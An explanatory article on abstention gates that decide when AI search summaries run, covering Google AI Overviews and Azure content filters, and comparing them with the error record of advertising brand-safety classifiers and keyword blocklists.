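# Abstention gates for generative AI features and the record of brand-safety classifiers in advertising

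## What is an abstention gate?

An abstention gate is a classifier or rule that decides whether an AI feature should run on a given request or page. Google's AI Overview, for example, is an AI-written summary that appears above the ordinary results for some searches and not for others. The online advertising industry has used similar tools for years to choose which web pages may carry ads.

One example of the AI version is Google's decision in January 2026 to stop showing an Overview for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reports that The Guardian had found the summary gave many numbers without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease might mistake a bad result for a normal one and put off follow-up care. Google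 replied that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information to be accurate. When Gizmodo tried the search, short excerpts from ordinary web results had replaced the Overview.

The liver searches look like exceptions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions over three days in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set with marking criteria written by physicians for every question. With a median of 31 words, they were longer than ordinary searches, so the share for everyday health searches may well differ.

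### Where a gate can sit

A search engine that writes summaries receives a query, fetches pages that seem relevant, and has a language model draft an answer from them. A gate can sit at any of these steps.

A gate on the query acts before the model writes anything. It is fast and takes little compute, but it can use only the typed words. Google did not explain how it removed the liver summaries, though the first version of the block seems to have been narrow. According to the news site Storyboard18, rewordings such as "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still brought up an Overview at first, and checks some hours later found none. Even then, Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its separate AI search.

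A gate on the source material acts after retrieval. Hospitals and health services publish plenty about liver tests, but a rare or nonsensical search may return few reliable pages, and a summary based on unreliable pages will be poor. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) calls such gaps "data voids" and describes changes meant to keep Overviews from appearing for these searches.

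A gate that checks the draft answer has the most information, since it can compare the draft with the pages the model drew on. It is also the most expensive, because the company has already paid for the draft, and the user has already waited for it.

Google gives more detail about the search product it sells to businesses than about its public search engine. Google Cloud lists eleven reasons why the business product may skip an AI answer. The list isn't sorted by stage, but most of the descriptions make the stage clear. Five reasons concern the query, which may be hostile, try to talk the model out of its instructions, not ask for an answer (two reasons cover this), or fall into a class the customer has defined. Two concern the retrieved results, which may contain nothing relevant or nothing relevant enough. Two concern the draft answer, which may be unhelpful or poorly "grounded", meaning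 that the retrieved text does not support it. The last two are violations of Google's policy and of the customer's own policy, which could occur at more than one stage.

Designers can also run several gates in sequence, starting with the fastest. Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026) describe such a system in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*. Each stage may allow the request, constrain it or abstain. Keyword and pattern checks take under a millisecond, and only the harder cases go on to slower classifiers. They estimate an average delay of about 4 milliseconds, assuming the first stage settles 70% of requests.

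### Gates, refusals and filters

In a refusal, the feature runs and the model itself declines, so the user still reads the feature's output, even if it is only an apology. A gate on the query instead abstains before the model receives the question.

A complaint on a Microsoft support forum shows the difference. Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, describes a voice assistant that answered questions about vaccination from public-health documents. It answered "Are vaccines safe?", but "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" produced an error code before the model had generated a reply. The developers had instructed the model to stay factual and to refer people to health professionals where appropriate, but these instructions didn't help because the question never reached the model. A Microsoft moderator attributed the block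 to a false positive. One developer's account can't establish how common such blocks are, but it does show why better instructions or training, which can stop a model from refusing needlessly, may not fix a gate's mistakes.

A content filter in the narrow sense removes some material and leaves the rest, such as by dropping an explicit image from a page of results but still showing the page. Some product names use the term more broadly. Microsoft's "content filtering" system runs classifiers over both the user's prompt and the model's completion and grades text on four levels of severity, from safe to high. The system acts as a gate when it blocks a prompt, as it did for Rota's callers.

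Research papers also blur the distinction between gates and model refusals. *Know Your Limits*, a 2024 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether by the model or another part of the system, and includes partial and hedged answers. An abstention rate from this literature may therefore count both a gate's blocks and a model's refusals.

### Two grounds for abstaining

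A gate may block a feature because the subject is unfit for it, or because the answer is likely to be wrong.

Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method*, reported that people who searched for news of the death of a former television presenter's brother got AI summaries that prominently displayed details of his suicide. The objection is to summarizing this subject at all, so it would stand even if the summary were accurate. The liver test case is different because reference ranges are an acceptable subject for a summary, and one that took account of age and sex would have answered much of the criticism.

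Google gives both reasons for withholding Overviews. It tries to keep them off "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics", and it aims to show them only where it has high confidence in their quality. A gate against likely errors should let more answers through as the model improves, and its owner can check whether to loosen it by measuring how often the answers are wrong. A gate against unsuitable subjects depends on a judgment about what the feature is for, which a more accurate model does not change.

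Wen and colleagues divide the causes of abstention more finely, into the query, the model's knowledge and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is an ambiguous query because more than one film has that title. A question about who wrote a nonexistent novel is outside the model's knowledge. A request for a tutorial on picking a front door lock conflicts with human values. The first two causes mostly mean that an answer is likely to be wrong, and the third means that the subject is unfit.

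The survey also puts this into symbols, which show how the grounds for abstaining bear on where a gate can sit. Let x be the query and y the draft answer. The system scores each of the following from 0 to 1:

- a(x), how far the query can be answered at all;
- c(x, y), how confident the model is in its draft;
- h(x) and h(x, y), how well the query alone, and the query together with the draft, accord with human values.

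If any score is 0 the system abstains, and if all are 1 it answers. The designer has to choose a rule for combining the scores in all other cases. A gate can compute a(x) and h(x) before the model starts because they need only the query, but c(x, y) and h(x, y) need a draft. Checking the query is therefore often enough to detect an unfit subject. Using a query check to prevent errors means estimating their likelihood from the kind of question, because the model's confidence in an answer can't be measured until the answer exists.

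Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to disable Overviews when health questions become "too complex or risky", but in their data Overviews did worse on complex questions than on simple ones and no worse on risky ones. Overviews earned 76.7% of the available points for accuracy and completeness on simple questions, 28.8% on those of medium complexity and 35.7% on the most complex. Part of that gap may come from the marking, since the criteria for simple questions leaned on points of general consensus, which Overviews usually met. Answers to high-risk questions scored 52.4%, against 26.7% for low-risk ones, and they still scored higher (35.9% against 22.5%) after the researchers removed the credit for sending people to emergency care. The case for a gate on risky questions therefore has to be that a bad answer does more damage there. Bad answers were not rare. Where physicians had named a specific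 false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of Overviews made at least one.

### Counting the errors

Most classifiers return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which the gate blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more unfit cases and also blocks more good ones. (Some scores run the other way. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation describes a grounding score from 0 to 1 on which high is good, and with the settings in Google Cloud's *GroundingSpec* a customer can filter answers at a low or a high threshold. There the high threshold is the strict one.)

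In a made-up example, a gate handles 10,000 medical searches, 500 of which should not get a summary. The base rate, the share of all cases that should be blocked, is 5%. A "positive" is a case that the gate flags as unfit.

| | Gate blocks the summary | Gate lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| **Should be blocked (500)** | 400 correct blocks | 100 misses: under-blocking |
| **Fit to run (9,500)** | 380 false positives: over-blocking | 9,120 correct passes |

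Three ratios describe this gate:

- Recall is the share of unfit cases that it caught: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of fit cases that it blocked: 380 of 9,500, or 4%.
- Precision is the share of its blocks that were right: 400 of 780, or about 51%.

Nearly half of what this gate blocked was fit to run, even with a false positive rate of only 4%, because fit cases far outnumber unfit ones. If the base rate drops to 1% and the classifier stays the same, the gate makes 80 correct blocks and 396 wrong ones, and precision falls to about 17%. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

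The rows of the table are harder to fill in than the columns. When the ground for abstaining is an unfit subject, reviewers can read the query and argue about which row it belongs in. When the ground is a likely error, the row depends on whether the answer would have been wrong, and there is no answer to inspect if the gate stopped the request at the query. This difficulty appears in Wen and colleagues' formulas, which count a wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention, but also count every abstention on an answerable question as a mistake, even when the model would have answered incorrectly.

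A gate can also measure the wrong thing. Agnoli and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.01) between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and how accurate it was by the physicians' criteria. This suggests that a gate set to block poorly grounded medical summaries would have blocked accurate ones at about the same rate as inaccurate ones.

### Fallback and failure

The fallback is what the user gets when the gate blocks the feature. In a typical example from Google Cloud's *Get search summaries (Legacy)*, the service withholds the summary, returns the search results as usual with the line "We do not have a summary for your query", and records the reason in a separate field. Without that record, the site's owner would struggle to tell a deliberate block from a fault.

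The harm from over-blocking depends on the fallback. Someone at a screen who loses a summary still has the links, but a caller to a voice assistant cannot skim a page of results. The fallback is also not always safer. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. It found medical safeguards in only 11% of Overviews and 7% of featured snippets, the highlighted answers also shown on Google's results pages. A gate that replaced Overviews with snippets would therefore not have made safeguards more common.

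A gate's classifier can also crash or take too long, so the engineers have to decide in advance what happens then. If the gate "fails open", the feature runs by default, and in the invented example all 500 unfit searches get a summary instead of 100. If it "fails closed", the feature stays off, and all 9,500 fit searches get the fallback instead of 380. Failing closed seems to do little harm for medical questions when users still get ordinary search results, but it is a harder choice for a product that has nothing else to offer.

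An abstention gate that is switched off lets everything through, as does one that fails open. Google Cloud's *AnswerGenerationSpec* has checks for hostile queries, attempts to override the model's instructions and queries that seek no answer, but all three are off until the customer turns them on.

### Why compare with advertising?

Advertisers have long paid for brand safety tools, which keep their ads away from content considered unfit for any advertiser. The tools score a web page, or match it against a list of forbidden words, and then run or withhold the ad. A gate on an AI summary makes much the same decision, and the advertising tools have made it at enormous scale for years. Outsiders have also measured how much legitimate news the tools blocked and how much unsuitable material they passed. The two uses differ in some ways. An advertising classifier has a whole published page to read,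 while a gate on a search may have only five words. A wrongly blocked ad also loses a publisher income, while a searcher who misses a summary may hardly notice. AI gates may therefore go wrong in the same ways as advertising classifiers, but advertising's error rates are not a reliable estimate of theirs.

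## How do brand-safety tools decide where ads may run?

News sites sell much of their advertising one page view at a time. When a reader opens an article, software offers the ad space to many buyers, collects their bids and picks an ad, usually before the page finishes loading. Brand-safety tools send the buyers' software a rating of the article, so that an advertiser can stay out of the auction when it doesn't want its ad beside that content.

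### One page view

Suppose the article is about a fatal drunk-driving crash, and a brewer has an ad to place. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, describe the machinery, which in this case would work roughly as follows:

1. The publisher's ad server, the software that fills the ad slots on its pages, puts a slot up for auction on an exchange.
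2. The exchange sends details of the slot, including some form of the page's address, to the software that bids for advertisers. The industry calls this buying software a demand-side platform.
3. The brewer's buying software gets the page's rating from a verification company, such as DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science.
4. The software compares the rating with the brewer's settings. If the page fails, it makes no bid.
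5. The ad server shows the winner's ad, or an ad from a company that bought space directly from the publisher.

If the brewer doesn't bid, the reader sees another ad and can't tell that the brewer opted out. The publisher can still sell the slot, but may get less for it with one fewer bidder.

Verification companies store their ratings, so the buying software can look one up by the page's address. If a page has no rating yet, according to Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*, Google's buying software sends the address to Integral Ad Science, typically gets a rating within 24 hours, and doesn't bid on the page in the meantime. An advertiser that has excluded only alcohol therefore also misses every unrated page, whatever its subject. In the terms used earlier for AI gates, the check fails closed. That could hurt news sites in particular, because they publish new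 pages all day and a story may lose most of its readers within a day or two. However, Integral Ad Science advertises classification in "near real-time", so the wait may often be much shorter than 24 hours.

### Checks before and after the bid

Tools that check a page before the bid ("pre-bid") often have little information about it. *Understanding Brand Safety & Brand Suitability in a Contemporary Media Landscape* (2020), a guide from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, shows how exchanges may shorten a page's address. In one example, bidders see only "espn.com", while the full address ends in "nba/curry_shoot_streak.html". With only the short version, a tool can judge the site as a whole but can't tell one article from another.

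The page's full address may become available only when the winning ad is about to appear, so advertisers add a second check, using code attached to the ad that examines the page on arrival. If the page fails, blocking replaces the ad with a neutral substitute, while monitoring lets the ad run and records the problem so that the buyer can avoid that site in future. As IAB puts it, the buyer can't stop the first $100 from going to an undesired publisher but can stop $100,000. Advertisers can also use monitoring to see which pages a forbidden word would catch before they block ads with it.

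The later check has better information, but it comes after the purchase. IAB says that tools matching keywords in page addresses mostly block ads at this stage, and that the advertiser still pays for the space. Even the later check can lack information, because browsers have tightened their privacy settings and sometimes show the ad's code only the site's name. Gating a query or a draft answer involves the same trade-off between checking early and having more information.

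### Keyword blocklists

The older kind of tool, the keyword blocklist, blocks an ad when a listed word appears in a page's address or text. If "shooting" is on the list and in the address, the tool blocks the ad regardless of what the page is about.

IAB gives an example of each kind of error. A list containing "shooting" blocks an article about a meteor shower because its address includes "100-shooting-stars-an-hour". A list containing "death" and "drunk driving" lets through a newspaper report of a woman's death in a crash with a suspected drunk driver, because the address gives only the newspaper section and an article number. Searching the full text would catch more such reports, but it could also block more pages that use a listed word innocently.

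Lists also go out of date. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, gives an example in AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters' Brand-Safe Stories*. After the 2019 Notre-Dame fire, some brands added "Paris" to their lists. Many never removed it, and five years later they were blocking coverage of the Paris Olympics.

Verification companies now advise against relying on keyword blocking, but they still offer it. Srishti Gupta, chief product officer at Integral Ad Science, told AdExchanger that clients need a choice. An advertiser may also have keyword lists in several places, including its buying software, and Integral Ad Science says this can make excessive blocking hard to spot.

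### Categories and risk levels

Newer tools use language classifiers, which analyze the words of a page together and assign the page to categories such as crime or alcohol, often with a risk level. Such a classifier should recognize the meteor article as astronomy. DoubleVerify's *DV 2025 Annual Report* describes a system that evaluates both the address and the content of a page in more than 40 languages. The system combines machine learning, a map of over 185,000 topics, and human specialists.

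Each company has its own categories. Smith and colleagues decoded the ratings attached to thousands of news articles and found these schemes:

| Company | Categories | How it grades them | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | All simply present or absent | Crime, arms, tobacco |
| DoubleVerify | 17 | 12 as low, medium or high risk; 5 as present or absent | Vehicle disasters, profanity, celebrity gossip |
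| Integral Ad Science | 29 | 18 by level of risk; 11 as present or absent | Violence, protests, infectious diseases |

Integral Ad Science also distinguishes news from entertainment and video games in 11 of its graded categories, so an advertiser can treat a report of a killing differently from a game review.

These counts vary by source. Google's *Brand safety targeting* lists more than 20 DoubleVerify categories that buyers can use, and DoubleVerify says it has over 100. The 17 are probably just the ones that appeared on the news pages in the study.

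Many of the categories describe an article's subject and imply no fault in the article. A careful report on a flood belongs under natural disasters, but an advertiser that excludes that category will still avoid the report. Even a perfect classifier could therefore keep advertising money from a good deal of sound journalism. In practice, the companies often disagree about the same article.

### From ratings to a rule

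A rating blocks ads only if an advertiser chooses to act on it. On Quantcast, an ad-buying platform, the buyer chooses the level of risk to exclude in each of Integral Ad Science's categories, and the software leaves matching pages out of the bidding. The levels can be stricter than their names suggest. Google says that "moderate risk" covers alcohol, tobacco and partial nudity, including swimsuits, and that most brands generally accept it. "High risk" means graphic or moderately offensive content that is still legal.

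Let r be a page's rating in one category, from 0 for no risk to 3 for high risk, and let t be the highest rating the advertiser accepts in that category. The software may bid only if r ≤ t in every category.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a beer company might avoid articles about alcoholism, drug abuse and drunk driving but not care about other sensitive subjects. As a hypothetical example, the beer company could set t to 1 for alcohol, 0 for drug abuse and vehicle disasters, and 3 for everything else, while a toy maker could set t to 0 for every subject.

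| Page | Ratings | Brewer | Toy maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal drunk-driving crash | Alcohol 3, vehicle disasters 2 | No bid | No bid |
| Wine guide for Thanksgiving | Alcohol 1 | May bid | No bid |
| Bank robbery | Crime 2 | May bid | No bid |

One category over its limit is enough to stop a bid, so errors add up as an advertiser excludes more categories, even if each category's error rate is low. If each category wrongly flagged 1% of suitable pages, independently of the others, an advertiser that excluded 10 categories would lose about 10% of suitable pages (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and one that excluded 29 would lose about 25%. The true total would be lower because real categories overlap, and one confusing article may set off several at once.

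Advertisers can also make exceptions. Integral Ad Science sells a list of trusted publishers whose pages bypass the filters. It also sells settings that exempt news homepages, which tend to trigger filters because they carry headlines on many subjects. An advertiser that blocks crime content elsewhere can block only high-risk crime content in the news, or none of it. These exceptions help publishers only if advertisers set them up.

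### Safety and suitability

In the strict sense, brand safety concerns only content unfit for any advertiser, such as IAB's examples of hate speech against a protected group and content that glamorizes illegal drugs. The industry calls this minimum standard the "floor", and a shared standards body published a common version of it. Brand suitability covers lawful but sensitive content above the floor, which each advertiser can choose to accept or avoid.

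Two articles about alcohol in IAB's guide illustrate the difference. One is called "Top 5 Drinks that Smash You Surprisingly Fast", and the other is about wines to go with a Thanksgiving turkey. Neither falls below the floor, but some advertisers would avoid the first and accept the second. The invented toy maker avoids both. The decision often depends on the combination of ad and page. The guide lists a candy-bar ad beside an article about diabetes as a poor match, but a company that sells glucose monitors might pay extra for that space.

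This makes errors harder to count than in the earlier medical search example, where each search either should or should not have had a summary. Reviewers can try to agree on one right answer for a page below the floor. Above the floor, blocking the wine guide is correct for the toy maker but would be a false positive for the brewer, even if both use the same accurate rating. An outsider who sees a page's "low" alcohol rating can't tell whether blocking the page was a mistake without knowing what the advertiser wanted.

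### How the industry arose

Early brand-safety work dealt largely with malware, spam and adult content. The problem became much more public in 2017, when AT&T, Pepsi, Verizon and other large advertisers withdrew their ads from YouTube after finding them beside extremist or otherwise inappropriate material. Smith and colleagues note that YouTube already had keyword-based controls at the time. The episode was an embarrassing failure of under-blocking because anyone could see the brand's ad next to the offending video, whereas over-blocking leaves no such visible evidence.

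Large technology companies also bought into the business. Oracle bought Moat, a verification company, in 2017 for a reported $850 million, and a year later paid about $400 million for Grapeshot, which sold brand-safety and contextual tools, according to VideoWeek (2024). AdExchanger's *Inside The Fall Of Oracle's Advertising Business* reports that Oracle later decided to close its advertising division and support the products only until the end of September 2024. The Oracle ratings in Smith and colleagues' study therefore describe a tool that advertisers can no longer buy.

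DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science remain. DoubleVerify measured about 9.5 trillion ad transactions for more than 2,500 customers in 2025, and its fees depend on the number of ads it measures. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, is buying it for $13.60 a share (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). Integral Ad Science has started to check the surroundings of ads in ChatGPT, in a pilot for a small group of advertisers (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*). The same companies may therefore end up rating AI conversations as well as news pages.

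### Why outsiders can see some of the ratings

In an ordinary auction, the rating passes between companies' servers, where neither readers nor researchers can see it. But some publishers also load ratings in the reader's browser. When an article opens, code on the page requests a rating from the verification company, which returns a stored one or rates the page on the spot. The code then adds the rating to the ad request it sends to Google Ad Manager, a widely used ad server, which can consider it when choosing an ad. Because the code runs on the reader's machine, anyone with a suitable tool can read the rating.

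Smith and colleagues used such a tool, made by Forbes, on the 250 most popular news sites in their list and found ratings on 55 of them. They added four sites from a cooperating publisher and dropped sites that were not in English or always redirected to a subscription page. The final sample had 3,219 rated articles from 51 sites. Many ratings were only strings of digits, which the researchers decoded with access to a demand-side platform.

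This method gives outsiders a rare view of the classifiers' output, but only for sites whose publishers load the ratings in the browser. Other sites may differ, and advertisers can still use ratings of their articles. The browser data also lack the advertisers' settings. For Integral Ad Science, which typically gives no overall verdict, Smith and colleagues counted an article as "unsafe" if it had a flag in any category, however low the risk. Some advertisers would refuse such a page, but others would bid on it as usual.

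## How much legitimate news have these tools blocked?

In 2025, Integral Ad Science and Reuters tested how much of the news agency's suitable coverage a typical keyword blocklist would catch. They counted only pages that Integral's own classifier had rated low or medium risk. AdExchanger reports that the list would catch 54% of these pages in the news section. In the lifestyle section it would catch only 4.27%, but those pages accounted for 13.5% of the section's ad impressions (the number of times ads were shown to readers). One of the lifestyle pages was about the filming of *The Devil Wears Prada 2* and had "shot" in its web address.

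Integral Ad Science estimates that replacing seven common keywords with its own categories would reduce the amount of blocked content by 58%.

The test didn't use a live campaign, so the 54% is what a list would have flagged if an advertiser had applied it. Integral Ad Science also sells the classifier used to determine which pages were fit for ads, and recommends it as the replacement for keywords. If that classifier cleared some unsuitable pages, the test counted correct keyword matches on them as mistakes. The 54% is therefore the rate at which two of the company's tools disagreed, and treating it as an error rate assumes that the newer tool is right. Some of the flagged pages may also have been medium risk, which a cautious advertiser would have avoided anyway.

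### Pages, impressions and blocks

Srishti Gupta of Integral Ad Science told AdExchanger that keywords alone block just 0.25% of the ad impressions on the company's platform, which seems hard to reconcile with the first figure. But Phil Andraos of Reuters said advertisers appear to use extensive blocklists "in the majority of cases".

All of this can be true, because a block rate that looks trivial across a verification company's whole platform could be serious for a newspaper. In an invented example, flagged pages draw half of a news site's impressions, and advertisers with long blocklists buy half of its ads. The lists then block a quarter of the ads on that site. If such sites supply 1% of the impressions the company handles, and keywords block nothing elsewhere, the rate for the whole platform is 0.25%.

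The word "alone" lowers the company's figure further because it excludes any ad that another filter would also have stopped. The figure probably also omits the effect of keyword lists in advertisers' buying software, which prevent the bid, so there is no ad to block.

A share of pages can also differ widely from a share of impressions. At Reuters, the flagged lifestyle pages' share of impressions was about three times their share of pages. At Reach, a British newspaper group, 15% of the 3,000 articles published on January 10, 2020 contained "Manchester", "shot" or "strip", compared with 8% of the articles that people read that day, according to Digiday's *The ‘sperm whale’ problem*. Gupta warned against reading the 54% as a share of impressions, and these two cases suggest that the share of impressions could be well above or below it.

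A keyword block applies only to the advertisers that use the list. Keyword lists blocked 56% of the publisher Reach's articles around England's semi-final at the Euro 2024 football tournament, according to data from Mantis, Reach's brand-safety tool. The Media Leader reports that the blocks came from 174 brands.

### The $2.8 billion estimate

The best-known figure for the money lost is $2.8 billion for US news publishers in 2019, or $3.2 billion with Britain, Japan and Australia added. The US figure comes from CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019). CHEQ, a cybersecurity company that sells an AI-based alternative to keyword lists, commissioned the study and carried it out with the University of Baltimore's Merrick School of Business, partly using its own data. AdExchanger's article wrongly credits the figure to a study by Stagwell, a marketing group,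 possibly because Stagwell's chief executive, Penn (2025), repeated it in *Stagwell CEO* without naming a source. Stagwell's own research is mostly about whether an ad beside hard news harms the brand.

CHEQ's calculation multiplies three shares:

- keyword lists apply to 80% of the ads on premium news sites;
- 40% of the content on those sites is safe;
- the lists wrongly block 57% of that safe content.

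Multiplying 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.57 gives 18.24% of ad revenue. That share of the $12 billion CHEQ gives for US online news advertising is $2.19 billion, not $2.8 billion.

The published losses fit better if the $12 billion is what publishers had left after the blocking. Revenue without any blocking would then have been 12 ÷ (1 − 0.1824), or $14.68 billion, and the loss $2.68 billion. The other three countries fit this reading closely:

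| Country | Online news ad revenue ($ million) | Loss by the stated formula | Loss if revenue is what remained | Loss as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 12,000 | 2,189 | 2,677 | 2,800 |
| Britain | 989 | 180 | 221 | 220 |
| Japan | 431.5 | 79 | 96 | 98 |
| Australia | 382 | 70 | 85 | 84 |

CHEQ doesn't mention this step when describing its method, and the US figure is still a little high, but the inputs matter more than the arithmetic.

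The 57% comes from an earlier test, CHEQ's *How Keyword Blacklists Are Killing Reach and Monetization* (2019). On July 18, 2019, the company checked the first 15 "uncontroversial, or positive" articles on each of 15 leading news sites, 225 in all, against a purchased list of 2,000 words. The share blocked ranged from 27% to 73% by site, but that is only a range of 4 to 11 articles out of 15. CHEQ chose the articles and decided what counted as safe, and a single day's news is weak evidence for a year's losses in four countries.

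The test also seems to have searched the full text, since it flagged a 1,700-word sports story for one mention of an ankle injury. DoubleVerify says its keyword tool checks only a page's address. That would catch far fewer passing mentions, so the 57% is probably too high for tools of that kind. But CHEQ says it avoided the harshest lists in use, some of which block any article that mentions "gay" or "Muslim". The 54% from Reuters does not confirm the 57%, because the two tests used different lists and different definitions of a safe page.

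CHEQ reveals even less about the other two inputs, saying only that researchers "determined" the 80% and arrived at the 40% through "extensive analysis". Its inputs imply that an advertiser's list wrongly blocks 22.8% of all content (40% × 57%), not counting the pages it correctly blocks. Guthrie Collin, then chief analytics officer at Dow Jones, gave a lower figure in the same report, saying that a standard list blocks ads on up to 20% of the site's content.

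Above all, the calculation counts every blocked ad as lost revenue, but another advertiser will often buy the slot at a lower price. Newsweek's chief executive, Dev Pragad, said in Digiday's *Media Briefing* in June 2025 that ad prices are 30% lower on pages flagged as unsafe. If that held across the industry, CHEQ's other inputs would give a US loss of about $0.8 billion (22.8% × 30% × $12 billion). This formula omits the 80% because Newsweek's price already reflects the advertisers that use no list. One publisher's discount isn't enough to replace the estimate, but changing this assumption cuts the total by more than two thirds.

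The $2.8 billion figure is therefore weak evidence about the size of the loss, though a loss in the hundreds of millions is quite plausible. Smith and colleagues still cited the figure in 2026, correctly crediting CHEQ, and Media Update reports that INMA, an international association of news publishers, used it to argue that the damage is measurable.

### Safety labels on major newspapers

The Reuters and CHEQ tests both applied a sample list to chosen pages. In late 2020, the research firm Adalytics instead looked at labels that brand-safety companies had given to news articles. It used ratings that load in the reader's browser, as Smith and colleagues later did, but collected them from public web archives such as the Internet Archive.

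Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* gives these shares of articles marked unsafe:

- The Economist: 21.4% (424 of 1,980 articles);
- The New York Times: 30.3% (6,874 of 22,722);
- The Wall Street Journal: 43%;
- Vice: 52.8%.

These shares can't be compared directly with the 54% or the 57%. Those tests started from pages somebody had judged safe, while Adalytics counted all articles, including ones many advertisers would have good reason to avoid. At The Economist, Oracle's Moat tool marked 77% of obituaries and half of the Middle East and Africa section as unsafe, but few articles on business or finance. Obituaries are about deaths, so these percentages don't measure how often the classifiers were wrong.

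The result also depends on which tool labels the articles. The Wall Street Journal used both Moat and a Comscore tool, and the two agreed on whether an article was safe for only 58.7% of 25,730 Journal articles. The labels also did not seem to match a publisher's reliability. Tech Brew's *New Research Shows How ‘Brand Safety’ Algorithms Hurt Publishers* notes that an Oracle tool marked fewer articles unsafe on OANN, which the article calls friendly to disinformation, than on The Economist, Wired or The Wall Street Journal.

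Adalytics also found labels such as "neg_mastercard", which appeared on more than 10,000 of the New York Times articles, and interpreted them as individual companies' blocklists. Integral Ad Science denied in February 2021 that the data reported as advertiser blocklists were such lists. Its denial doesn't obviously cover the Mastercard label, which came from Oracle's Grapeshot, and it doesn't concern the "safe" and "unsafe" labels. But Adalytics had warned that it was inferring what the labels meant. It also had no data on page views or revenue, so it couldn't tell how many ads the labels had stopped.

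### Coronavirus coverage

Data on ads that a tool actually blocked are rarer, but some emerged during the pandemic. A source gave BuzzFeed News internal data for a major division of a Fortune 50 company, which typically spent about $3 million a month on news and technology sites. Integral Ad Science blocked 3% of the ads the brand tried to place on the New York Times site in January 2020, 6% in February and 36% in the first three weeks of March. According to BuzzFeed News' *Coronavirus Ad Blocking Is Starving Some News Sites Of Revenue*, the March rate was 29% at CNN, 45% at The Washington Post, 50% at The Guardian and 70% at Canada's Global News. The tool blocked over 35 million of the brand's ads that month across more than 100 news sites in 14 countries.

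That advertiser may have been unusually cautious, but many others took the same approach. Digiday's *Coronavirus climbs up keyword block lists, squeezing news publishers’ programmatic revenues* reported that "coronavirus" rose from the eighth most common word on news publishers' blocklists in January to the second in February, behind "Trump". By mid-March, more than 3,000 advertisers were blocking it through Integral Ad Science. The company later counted more than 1.3 billion ads kept off pages containing the word, according to a news article preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories.

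Much of this coverage was harmless by the vendors' own standards. Oracle found that 76% of content containing "coronavirus" passed its safety check. CHEQ estimated that about 60% of blocked coronavirus stories were safe, including an article that recommended Tom Hanks films and mentioned that he had caught the virus. Both companies sold tools meant to replace keyword lists. Even by their figures, at least some advertisers would have wanted to avoid a sizable minority of the articles.

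The effect on publishers' revenue is less clear. BuzzFeed News itself had 56% of the brand's ads blocked in March, yet its spokesman, Matt Mittenthal, said it saw no problem with keyword blocking and no dip in its overall revenue from automated ad sales. Other advertisers may have filled the gaps, and the brand may have paid for some of the blocked ads, as happens when a tool blocks an ad after the space has been bought. But a British publisher quoted in CHEQ's 2019 report said that high block rates had led clients to demand refunds or not to book again.

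Advertisers were also cutting their budgets for reasons unrelated to news content. In a survey of 142 publishers for IAB's *Coronavirus* (2020), news publishers were twice as likely as others to report that advertisers had blocked their pages because of coronavirus content. But large majorities of both groups said buyers were cancelling, pausing or adjusting campaigns. So a fall in a newspaper's ad revenue that spring can't all be attributed to blocking.

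The revised edition of CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2020) estimates that US news sites would lose $1.3 billion to keyword blocking from February to June. It assumes that coronavirus stories drew a third of page views and that keyword lists blocked 80% of the ads on them. With monthly revenue of $1 billion, that is a loss of about $264 million a month, or $1.3 billion over five months.

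The 80% in the 2019 report was the share of ads subject to any keyword list, so using it here assumes that every list included coronavirus terms. The total also includes blocks that CHEQ considered correct. With only 60% of the stories safe, over-blocking would cost about $0.8 billion, even if every blocked ad were a total loss.

The blocking eased before June. Lisa Utzschneider, then chief executive of Integral Ad Science, said in spring 2020 that blocking of coronavirus keywords had fallen since mid-March by 80% in the US and 77% in Britain. But in a follow-up IAB survey, FA Magazine reported, 18% of news publishers said restrictions had loosened, and more than half said nothing had changed.

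In Britain, Newsworks, the marketing body for national newspapers, forecast that coronavirus blocklists would cost its members more than £50 million over three months. It also said they had lost £170 million to blocklists in 2019. That figure is so close to the £167 million in CHEQ's report that it may well not be independent. The £50 million was a forecast, but in May 2026 The Media Leader described it as money that publishers had collectively lost.

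### What a flagged page costs a publisher

A publisher can estimate the cost of blocking more accurately by comparing what its flagged and unflagged pages earn. Besides Newsweek's 30% discount, Reach told Digiday that articles mentioning "Trump" and "war" bring in 20% less revenue. Vice found in June 2020 that its coverage of George Floyd's death and the protests that followed earned 57% less than its other news, and attributed the gap to advertisers' blocking. None of the three publishers said its flagged pages earned nothing. Ads on pages about grim subjects might sell for less even without blocking tools, so these gaps may overstate the tools' effect.

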